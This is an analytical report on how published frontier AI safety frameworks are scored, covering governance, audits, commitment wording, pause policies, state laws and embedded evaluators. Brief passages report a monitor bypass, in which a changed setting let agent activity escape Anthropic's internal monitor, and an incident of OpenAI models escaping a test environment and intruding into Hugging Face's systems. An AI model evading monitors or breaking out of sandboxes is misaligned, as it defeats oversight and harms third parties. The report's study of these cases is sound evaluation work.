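Most companies have written rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model, but far fewer have assigned anyone to challenge those decisions. Ten of the twelve score 50% or higher for their decision rules, and six score 75%.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment decisions and makes sure the policy has enough resources. Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear whether this officer belongs to the first line or the second. The difference matters because an officer who approves a release can't also be its independent critic. Under the version of the policy they graded, the officer and the chief executive made the final decision together, which looks more like the first line. The 75% score therefore seems generous if the role is meant to challenge management.

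OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends safeguards, and a board committee that can demand information and reverse decisions. Each earns 90%. But the advisory group gets only 50% for its ability to challenge management, because OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without it. This gap looks small because the six criteria on advice and challenge count equally in the version the Future of Life Institute published in July 2025. A company could get five-sixths of those marks with a risk officer, a committee and good reporting systems, but nobody able to challenge management.

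G42's Frontier AI Governance Board consists of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel. Despite its name, it is a management committee and not part of the board of directors. G42 gets 90% for its management committee but 10% or less for board oversight.

Internal audit is the biggest gap. OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere all score 0% on it. Microsoft's 50% is based on one sentence, which places the framework under the company's wider governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues can't tell whether Microsoft's auditors would examine AI risks or only check that staff had followed procedure.

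A zero for internal audit probably means different things at different companies. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA very likely have internal auditors already because they are large listed companies, though their frameworks give those auditors no role. Magic may have none. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) recommends that big technology companies give their existing audit teams responsibility for AI and that research labs create audit teams. Expanding an existing team's role is a much smaller change than creating a team, so a grader could reasonably be less patient with Amazon than with Magic.

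Scores for protected reporting also depend on the details of a policy, which a grader who only checks that one exists would miss. Anthropic's policy promised staff an anonymous way to report violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI gets 25% because its framework includes a whistleblower policy but no promise not to retaliate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) noted that OpenAI was the only company it assessed to have published its full whistleblowing policy, and had done so only after the press revealed highly restrictive non-disparagement terms.

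### Reading "will" and "may"

Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" lower than "we will", because outsiders can only hold a company to practices it has committed to in advance. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In the August version, it wrote only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. xAI also committed in February to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in August it changed this to "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, escalation and information sharing.

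Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, the company "will" update a safety case as it learns from red-teaming and revises its threat models, but in version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Version 2.0 also named three internal councils involved in governance, while version 3.0 refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". Staff may know who that is, but outsiders can no longer ask whether the right council approved a decision.

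Asking what the company would have to do to break a commitment is a better test than looking for the word "will."

| Wording | What would break it |
|---|---|
| "We will suspend training within 24 hours if the model crosses the threshold" | Training on the second day |
| "We will take appropriate action if the model crosses the threshold" | Almost nothing, since the company decides what is appropriate |
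| "We aim to suspend training if the model crosses the threshold" | Not trying, which would be hard to prove |
| "We may suspend training if the model crosses the threshold" | Nothing |

A grader should lower the mark for the word "may" when it gives freedom to the people whose conduct the framework is supposed to constrain, but not when it gives authority to the people who oversee them. For example, OpenAI's framework states that the board "may reverse a decision", which gives the board power over management. Without that sentence, the board committee would look weaker.

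Companies that word their frameworks loosely can cite published guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* says that a framework "may list firm commitments" to ensure that the company complies with it, and only "to the extent feasible". Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording suits a framework meant to help a company learn. It is much less suitable when regulators and the public use the framework to hold the company to account.

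### What OpenAI's framework obliges it to do

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, took a stricter approach to a single document. They classified its provisions by whether they demand, request, encourage, allow, discourage or refuse an action. The method comes from the study of how objects shape what people do with them, in which a speed bump discourages fast driving and a locked gate refuses entry. Only "demand" and "refuse" describe something people can't work around.

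Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework requests some evaluation in only three of 24 categories of AI risk and demands it in none. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they choose, appoints the Safety Advisory Group and decides how much money and staff the work gets. Leadership can also reject the group's advice or decide without hearing it. The board committee can intervene, but Coggins and colleagues count this only as a request for oversight because the committee does not have to act.

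These findings about who holds power are useful, and they help explain why a company can score 90% for an advisory committee that has no veto. The broader claim that the framework demands nothing is weaker. One reason Coggins and colleagues give is that the framework is "materially nothing more" than a PDF file. That is true of every company's framework, so they would all fail by this standard, and the method couldn't distinguish a firm promise from a vague one. They also apply the standard inconsistently when they conclude that the framework "refuses" to let the advisory group block leadership, since a PDF that can't make demands couldn't do that either.

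They also find that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with a medium capability for severe harm, because it dropped the "low" and "medium" levels from its framework. OpenAI said it dropped them because they had played no part in its decisions. "Allows" would be fairer than "encourages", but the concern is still reasonable, since a model just below the High threshold triggers no extra safeguards under the framework.

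A framework can also affect behavior without guaranteeing it. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Coggins and colleagues showed that the company's leadership could have decided otherwise, but they didn't show that it would have.

### Promises to pause

A promise to stop development is the hardest to grade because it could be the most expensive to keep. Schuett points out that this gives the people involved a strong incentive to conclude that their safeguards are adequate, and perhaps to follow the framework only superficially.

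No company scores above 50% for its policy on pausing, and eight score 25% or below. Anthropic's earlier policy got only 50%, although it committed the company to pause the training of more capable models. For models already in use, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" and mentioned withdrawing a model only as a last resort. OpenAI's policy, also at 50%, doesn't address withdrawing a model it has already released.

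Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's main argument was that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. The strength of this argument depends on how long the pause would last and how close competitors are. A company with a six-month lead could pause for three months and still be ahead. If its rivals were only two weeks behind, the same pause would put them in front, and the company might lose the influence it hoped to use for safety.

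Stelling and colleagues mention a second argument for flexibility, that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If crossing a threshold automatically stops the company's most important project, everyone involved has a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. The company can reduce that pressure by removing the commitment, or by keeping it and giving the assessment to people who don't answer to the project's managers, which is what the second and third lines are for. Independent assessors wouldn't help with the problem of competitors, though, so the first argument is the better reason for the change.

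Anthropic would lose points under a rubric that rewards firm commitments, but perhaps not many. Stelling and colleagues graded the earlier version of its framework. On their scale, a policy that leaves Anthropic free to pause without promising to do so would probably earn 10% or 25%. The policy on pausing has so little weight that even a fall from 50% to 10% would lower Anthropic's overall score by little more than one point. Many readers would consider the change to the pausing policy the most important in the document, and they could easily miss it in the total.

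On the GovAI rubric, the change would lower the grade for credibility, since the framework now does less to prevent a dangerous model from being built. It would raise the grade for feasibility, because the company is more likely to keep its remaining commitments. The transparency grade might also rise. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published extensive reasons for the change, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind weakened commitments without clear justification.

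If Anthropic would never have paused alone, its old promise was misleading, and removing it made the policy more accurate. But staff, journalists and directors could point to the promise and ask why the company hadn't stopped, even if they weren't certain Anthropic would keep it. Anthropic showed that a company can hold back without having promised to when it paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Still, readers of version 3 in February had no way to know when it would do so or how long it would wait.

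### Fines for breaking a framework

Legal penalties can make a company's promises more credible. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a three-part definition of accountability: outsiders can see what an organization does, some body can make it justify itself, and that body can impose consequences. Rost compares six arrangements for governing AI and finds that AI companies' voluntary commitments have the weakest institutional design. A published framework gives outsiders something to check, but it doesn't impose consequences by itself.

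Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish and implement frameworks.

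California's $1 million fine is small for the companies it covers. Their annual revenue is more than $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of it. Delaying a major model by a month could cost far more. Fines for several violations would add up, and the publicity might hurt more, but fines alone are unlikely to make a company keep an expensive promise.

Enforcement also requires someone to notice the violation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticizes SB 53 for having no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. If a company skipped a round of internal tests, outsiders would probably learn of it only from an employee. Whistleblower protection therefore matters more than its small share of a governance score suggests. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers,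 so a framework's failure to mention them may matter less in California than elsewhere.

The group also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard for what a company commits to, and that a company can discard a commitment by publishing an updated policy. The law therefore discourages quietly breaking a commitment more than openly withdrawing it. For example, a company that expects to miss a testing deadline in June could remove the deadline in May.

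Graders who care about enforceability also have to check which document contains a commitment. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, so a commitment that appears only in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy may not be enforceable in the same way. Zhu's count of weakened commitments included those that companies had moved to a companion document, but Anthropic may have made its commitments on security audits easier to enforce by moving them into the compliance framework.

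The fines also give companies more reason to write vaguely. A company that promises to test every six months could be fined up to $2 million for missing both deadlines in a year, while a promise to test "regularly" carries no such risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability but argue that frameworks exist to provide this kind of accountability. The more specific promise earns a higher score under their rubric, but going from almost no credit to full marks on evaluation frequency would add only a little over one point to a company's total, which is unlikely to outweigh the legal risk for a cautious company.

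## Grading external scrutiny and transparency

Outsiders can catch a company breaking its framework, or following a bad one, only if they can see what the company does. Rubrics therefore give credit for openness, which covers three distinct practices. A company can publish information about its models and decisions, ask experts whether its framework would work, or hire auditors to check whether staff follow it.

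Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with the biological weapons policy, tried each of these.

| Practice | What outsiders might learn | What they still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results | The latest model raised novices' scores by 17 points, just below the threshold of 20 | Whether the trial was any good, and what Larkfield left out |
| Expert review of the framework | The threshold has no safety margin, and users can keep retrying a filter that blocks 95% of requests | Whether Larkfield actually runs the trial |
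| Audit of compliance | The chief executive overruled the Head of Safety twice and told the board late once | Whether a threshold of 20 points keeps anyone safe |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) argues that publishing alone can't show whether a company deserves trust, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The GovAI rubric grades transparency and external scrutiny separately, so a company with a clear, detailed, well-explained framework but no outside checks could get an A for the first and an F for the second.

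### Scores for audits and openness

The SaferAI study has one criterion for external audit. Other criteria cover whether a company shares its test results and whether it reports on its risks and governance.

| Company | External audit | Sharing test results | Reporting on risks and governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | 25% | 72% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 90% | 72% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 75% | 53% |
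| Amazon | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| Cohere | 25% | 50% | 28% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 75% | 58% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 50% | 28% |
| Meta | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| xAI | 10% | 25% | 37% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 32% |
| Magic | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 50% | 37% |

G42 promises annual external audits of whether it complies with its framework, and says it will seek expert advice on its tests and safeguards. Anthropic promised third-party reviews about once a year but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". G42's 15-point lead is hard to justify. Its audits also check compliance, and Stelling and colleagues note elsewhere that it seeks the expert advice only "as deemed appropriate". Anthropic seems to have lost marks for stating a limit that G42's audits may share. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which is another reason to question the gap.

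A procedural review would easily catch a late round of tests, such as the one Anthropic disclosed after its policy's first year, but it might miss the weaknesses in that year's tests, because staff had run the tests and written them up.

OpenAI gets its 50% for committing to a different kind of scrutiny, namely outside checks of its security controls and stress tests of its safeguards. It does not commit to an audit of whether it follows its framework. The external audit score therefore mixes expert testing with compliance auditing, and a reader has to check the scoring notes to see which one a company has promised.

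All twelve companies score 0% on whether they promise not to interfere with outside findings. To earn credit, a framework must let outside evaluators write their reports independently. Suppose five groups test a model and one finds a serious problem. If the company controls what is published, the public may see the four clean reports and never hear of the fifth. Yet making this promise in full would raise a company's overall score by less than a fifth of a percentage point. That seems far too little, because the promise affects how much readers can trust every other outside report.

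### What a compliance review involves

A commitment to "commission an annual third-party review" could describe very different reviews. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* breaks such a review into six choices and describes three levels of ambition.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | The same, with an AI evaluation firm | The same, with experts in several fields |
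| Evidence | Organization charts, board minutes and similar documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also day-to-day operations, models and technical systems |
| Method | Grade the framework's commitments as written | Turn key commitments into specific checks | Turn them into an extensive set of checks |
| Public report | A statement that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
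| If the company fails | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays them until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The Big Four have reviewed compliance in many industries and know how to handle secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research, another organization that evaluates AI models, know the models well but had never conducted a compliance review when the paper came out in May 2025. The paper therefore suggests pairing the two kinds of reviewer.

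Each kind of evidence can expose a different failure. At Larkfield, an organization chart would confirm that there is a Head of Safety. Approval emails would show whether the Head of Safety had signed off on a release, and interviews might reveal that the chief executive had pressured them to do it. Only technical records would show whether the filters were switched on.

The method matters most when a framework is vague. In one of the paper's examples, the aim is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. The company turns this into yes-or-no checks, such as whether two named people monitor the safety case and whether staff review the threat models every quarter. The reviewer then tests a random sample of checks. Without this step, according to the paper, a review of vague commitments can become a box-ticking exercise.

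The board and senior managers would normally get a detailed report. In the two more ambitious versions, governments, industry bodies and large customers see more than the public. Staff could read a lightly redacted copy under a nondisclosure agreement, which might help because they are best placed to notice anything the reviewer missed.

Under the minimalist version, a company could fail its review, release a model the next day and tell the public only that a review took place. The paper describes this version as reasonable for a first attempt, and it may be, but a grader shouldn't give it as much credit as a review that can delay a release.

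### How much confidence an audit supports

An auditor's finding of no breach is much stronger evidence if the auditor could search the company's systems than if they read only three documents. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
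| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the whole company | The recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure confidence in the audit's conclusion, so a high level doesn't mean that the company is safe. An AAL-1 audit might find nothing wrong at a company where an AAL-2 audit would find a serious fault. A rubric that rewards companies for reaching AAL-2 should therefore report the auditors' findings separately, because a company could otherwise earn credit for a thorough audit that it failed.

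Their definition of auditing also combines two of the practices that Larkfield tried separately. Auditors would verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. Such audits would go well beyond the procedural reviews that Anthropic promised.

Audit findings can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that a change to a model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Under that rule, an annual audit's findings about who sits on a committee might stay valid all year, while its findings about how well a filter works might lapse within a month.

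Staff from METR, Apollo Research, SaferAI and the nonprofit AI research lab Transluce contributed to the paper. These organizations could gain work or influence if companies took its advice. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and few people outside such organizations have tried to audit a frontier developer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models through an external connection shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) identifies three problems with this approach. A model might do harm inside the company long before release. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. And a model may notice that it is being tested.

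In an embedded assessment, evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents much as an employee would, usually while working in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 as the first. The monitoring system covered only AI agent activity that it labeled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Changing a single setting altered the label and let the agents' activity bypass the monitor.

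Graders could not have found this flaw by reading a framework. A framework could earn full marks for a specific commitment to monitor internal agents even if the monitor was flawed. Even an auditor who interviewed the people in charge might have missed the flaw, since those people presumably didn't know about it either. METR called it "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

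The second embedded assessment followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the models' behavior. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

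Both companies promised more in September. Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators on an ongoing basis, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

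OpenAI's assessors have narrower jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model games its scoring).

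| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four pilots | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to an agreed scope | The same as staff who do similar work, with reasons for any refusal |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research | Continuous |
| Publication | METR publishes its risk assessments | Assessors publish their own findings, and OpenAI can ask for a delay | Detailed reports at least every quarter |
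| Redaction | Anthropic can require the removal of certain sensitive material | OpenAI can remove confidential information | Narrow grounds only, and the evaluator says whether a cut affects the conclusions |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilots looked much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. OpenAI presents the pilots as meeting a different commitment, the White House accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

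### Who controls the report

Under the limits Amodei proposed, a company could redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. These limits are much better than the terms of the Hugging Face investigation, which let OpenAI remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work.

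"Commercially sensitive" is still a broad category. Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples. Suppose a framework requires new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and the evaluators find that the company skipped them after a fivefold increase. The fivefold figure proves the breach, but competitors would also want to know it. The company could therefore remove the figure within the rules, and readers would see the conclusion without the evidence for it.

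Evaluators can reduce this problem by telling readers what is missing. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to go further and state whether each redaction affects their conclusions. METR acknowledged that its wider report on frontier risk, which drew on the March assessment, left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

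Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a company block publication, so that the public learned only the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause might persuade a nervous company to take part. But a grader should treat an assessment that includes it as almost the same as a private review, since the company would be most likely to use the clause when the findings were worst.

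Publication also doesn't oblige the company to fix anything. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee be accountable for the company's response and that evaluators take serious unresolved problems to the board or a similar body. METR's public account of its March assessment describes no such procedure, though Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings.

### How older rubrics would score these arrangements

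On the GovAI rubric, Anthropic's arrangement would probably earn a B for external scrutiny. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, which is close to a safety audit in the rubric's sense. Long-running access and public reports also count in the arrangement's favor. It falls short of an A because Anthropic can end it, and because checking whether staff follow a policy isn't the same as asking experts whether the policy is good enough.

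OpenAI's pilots would earn about a C. They bring in capable outsiders, Apollo Research and Transluce, to study alignment and the quality of tests, areas where mistakes could be serious. But neither is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework as a whole.

Neither company would gain points under the SaferAI criteria at first, because these arrangements appear in announcements and contracts, not in their frameworks. If OpenAI wrote the pilots into its framework as a permanent commitment, they could affect its scores on six criteria: external audit, non-interference, and the four on outside checks of tests and safeguards. Raising all six to 75% would add a little under three points to OpenAI's total. Many readers would consider that a small reward for letting independent experts examine unreleased models.

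The reward is small partly because of when SaferAI designed the criteria. They measure whether outsiders vet a company's methods or repeat its tests, but don't separately measure how much of the company those outsiders can see. A newer rubric could grade outsiders' access, control over the report and power to get problems fixed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes close to listing these criteria when it warns that the assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

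### What openness costs

Giving outsiders more access to a company's information can increase the risk of leaks. The paper on compliance reviews cites a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about 12 a year across all public companies. That count includes suppliers of every kind. But the theft of a frontier model's weights could do far more harm than an ordinary data breach, so the low rate isn't fully reassuring.

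Working on site can lower this risk. Evaluators who use company laptops in company offices don't need access over the internet, and the company can log what they open. But they may also overhear things outside their remit, and some trade secrets, such as how engineers approach a problem, are hard to hide. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, and point out that this could make evaluators less of a risk than the company's own staff, who may be free to leave for a rival.

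Lawsuits are a harder problem because they can penalize companies for volunteering for scrutiny. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company that invites evaluators in may likewise create evidence for a later lawsuit against it, while a competitor that refuses all scrutiny has no such report. Staff who know about this risk, or who fear for their jobs, may also withhold information from reviewers.

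None of these drawbacks justifies keeping everything secret. A company can publish, without helping an attacker or a competitor, who its evaluators are, what they are allowed to see and who can edit their reports. A grader could reasonably excuse a missing technical detail but mark a company down for hiding the terms of the review.

### Auditors who depend on access

An evaluator's approval means less the more the evaluator relies on the company's goodwill. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants.

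The evidence on evaluators' independence is mixed. METR found an embarrassing flaw at Anthropic and published it, which a captured evaluator would have been less likely to do. An evaluator also has a reputation to protect, since few people would value its reports if it always approved. But one published flaw doesn't show what METR would do if a finding threatened both a major release and METR's future access.

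The point about authority is stronger, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, and US regulators also station at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant. The law puts these supervisors and inspectors there, so banks and power companies can't remove them for writing a critical report.

Some changes would help even without a law. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, disclosing conflicts of interest and having peers outside the company check the findings. Brundage and colleagues want new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Graders could give credit if an evaluator's arrangement with the company runs for a fixed term that the company can't cut short. A fixed term would cost little and remove the easiest way to punish a critical evaluator.

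### Compulsory audits

Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, so these companies will no longer be able to avoid unwelcome findings by declining to hire an auditor. But each company will still choose its auditor, so it could look for a lenient one.

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include publishing a framework that describes how the company handles certain subjects. Under this wording, the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework would keep risk acceptable. The EU's code of practice calls for a different kind of scrutiny, in which qualified independent evaluators test models.

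Once the Illinois requirement takes effect, a promise of annual audits will no longer distinguish large developers from one another. A criterion that gives G42 90% and Anthropic 75% largely for making that promise will need to cover more, such as how much the auditors can see and whether the public can read their reports.

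## How the published frameworks scored

In the revised version of the SaferAI study, Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The table gives the overall scores and the scores on the four equally weighted dimensions. The last row is the "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary framework that combines the best-scoring provision on each criterion from any of the twelve companies.

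| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
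| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| **Peer ceiling** | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

Anthropic and OpenAI have almost the same overall score. OpenAI scores highest on identifying and analyzing risks, while Anthropic scores highest on treating and governing them. G42 ranks third because of its governance score; on the other three dimensions it averages 20%, behind Meta and Google DeepMind at 23%. xAI matches Google DeepMind on identifying risks but scores lowest on treating them, so its framework commits the company to little in response to the risks it identifies.

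Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all score below the median on governance, although Stelling and colleagues count them among the five companies with the most capable models. One explanation they offer is that companies haven't written their existing governance practices into their frameworks. In the first version of the study, they also noted that some companies with small safety teams outscored companies with larger ones, perhaps because safety staff who can't influence what a company promises in public can't influence its decisions either. That may be true at some companies, but lawyers at large companies also have good reasons to keep public promises short.

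The median leaves out companies that had promised a framework but not produced one. The first version listed six of these, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Counting each as 0% would lower the median from 18% to between 13% and 14%.

### Changes since the first version

Revising the study barely changed the overall results. Anthropic, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each lost one point, and the other seven companies kept the same total. The companies' ranking stayed the same, and the median went from 18.5% to 18%. None of Anthropic's four dimension scores changed, so its lost point probably comes from rounding.

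Larger changes to single criteria usually have little effect on the total scores. For example, the team cut xAI's score from 75% to 25% on naming who is responsible for each risk, which lowered its governance score by about three points and its total by less than one.

The reported peer ceiling rose from 52% to 54% only because the first version miscalculated it. For risk analysis, that version used Meta's score of 30% instead of combining the best provisions from every company, which would have given 39% and an overall ceiling of 54% or 55%. The abstract of the revised study has a similar mistake. It puts the ceiling at 51% by using OpenAI's 28% for risk analysis, while the appendix correctly uses 39%.

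SaferAI's governance scores for Google DeepMind and xAI fell after both companies weakened their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute published SaferAI's earlier scores for five companies in July 2025, shortly before the two companies revised their texts. By the first version of the full study, Google DeepMind had dropped from 16% to 12% and xAI from 23% to 19%. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had not revised their frameworks, each moved by only one point. The drops therefore look like more than noise, and they fit the changes in wording that Stelling and colleagues describe. But a four-point drop in governance lowers the total by only one point, so a reader who followed the overall scores would hardly have noticed.

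### What the peer ceiling suggests

The peer ceiling is three times the median score and 20 points above the score of the best real framework, so companies could greatly improve their scores by copying one another.

The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest for governance, at 55 points, and narrowest for risk analysis, at 22. At least one AI company has a good version of most governance practices, so Stelling and colleagues suspect that the others aren't using known practices, while the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet.

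The scores within risk treatment fit this explanation fairly well:

| Type of measure | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of the model | 28% | 74% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 25% | 40% |
| Assurance processes, mainly against loss of control | 6% | 38% |

Security teams can draw on decades of work on protecting computer systems. Amazon, which runs a large cloud business, is alone in reaching the 74%. Nobody has comparable experience in stopping people from misusing a language model, or in showing that a capable model won't act against its developer. For loss of control, companies mostly describe research they intend to do.

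The explanation works less well for risk analysis. Setting a risk tolerance accounts for 35% of that dimension, and the ceiling for this part is only 23%. A company doesn't need a new method to write that it will accept at most a 1% yearly chance of a given harm, to consult the public about that number, or to explain why it is higher than the norm in aviation. If one company did all of this well enough for full marks, the ceiling for risk analysis would rise from 39% to about 66%. Finding out whether a model stays within the tolerance is much harder, but most of the marks for that are in other criteria. The ceiling is therefore probably low partly because companies are reluctant to publish a number.

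### What the ceiling leaves out

A high score for a company with weak models may not be good evidence that the practice is feasible. A developer that never expects to build a dangerous model can promise almost anything, because it will probably never have to keep the promise. Stelling and colleagues raise this possibility. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score comes from outside the five companies they consider to be at the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

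The effect on the ceiling is smaller than one would expect from that number. Using only the best provisions from those five companies lowers the overall ceiling from 54% to about 48%. Governance falls the most, from 75% to about 61%, largely because the ceiling no longer includes G42's management risk committee and the stronger promises on audit. Risk analysis hardly changes. A company that copied only its closest competitors could still score far above 34%.

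Errors in grading also push the ceiling up. Suppose all twelve companies deserve 25% on a criterion, but the grader mistakenly gives one of them 50%. The average rises by only two points, while the ceiling doubles. The ceiling uses the highest of the twelve scores on each criterion, so a harsh error on one company rarely offsets a generous error on another. With scores this rough, the true ceiling is probably somewhat below 54%.

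Some provisions may also be hard for other companies to adopt. Anthropic gets 75% for having an oversight body outside its board of directors, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which receives reports on models and comments on policy changes. No other company scores above 10% on that criterion. A listed company such as Meta or Microsoft would probably find it harder to create a similar body than to name a risk officer, because the body would have to be compatible with the company's existing duties to shareholders.

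A framework that reached the 54% ceiling would still miss nearly half of the available marks, including almost all of those for finding unknown risks, so the ceiling is not a suitable target.

### Changing the weights

The overall scores weight the four dimensions equally, but a reader could reasonably weight them differently. For example, someone might count risk analysis for 40% and the other dimensions for 20% each, because they think a company can't choose sensible safeguards until it knows how much risk it will accept. OpenAI would then lead Anthropic, 32.2% to 31.6%. The table shows the six highest-ranked companies when each dimension in turn counts for 40%.

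| Dimension that counts for 40% | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32.6% | 33.0% | 22.8% | 21.6% | 20.8% | 16.0% |
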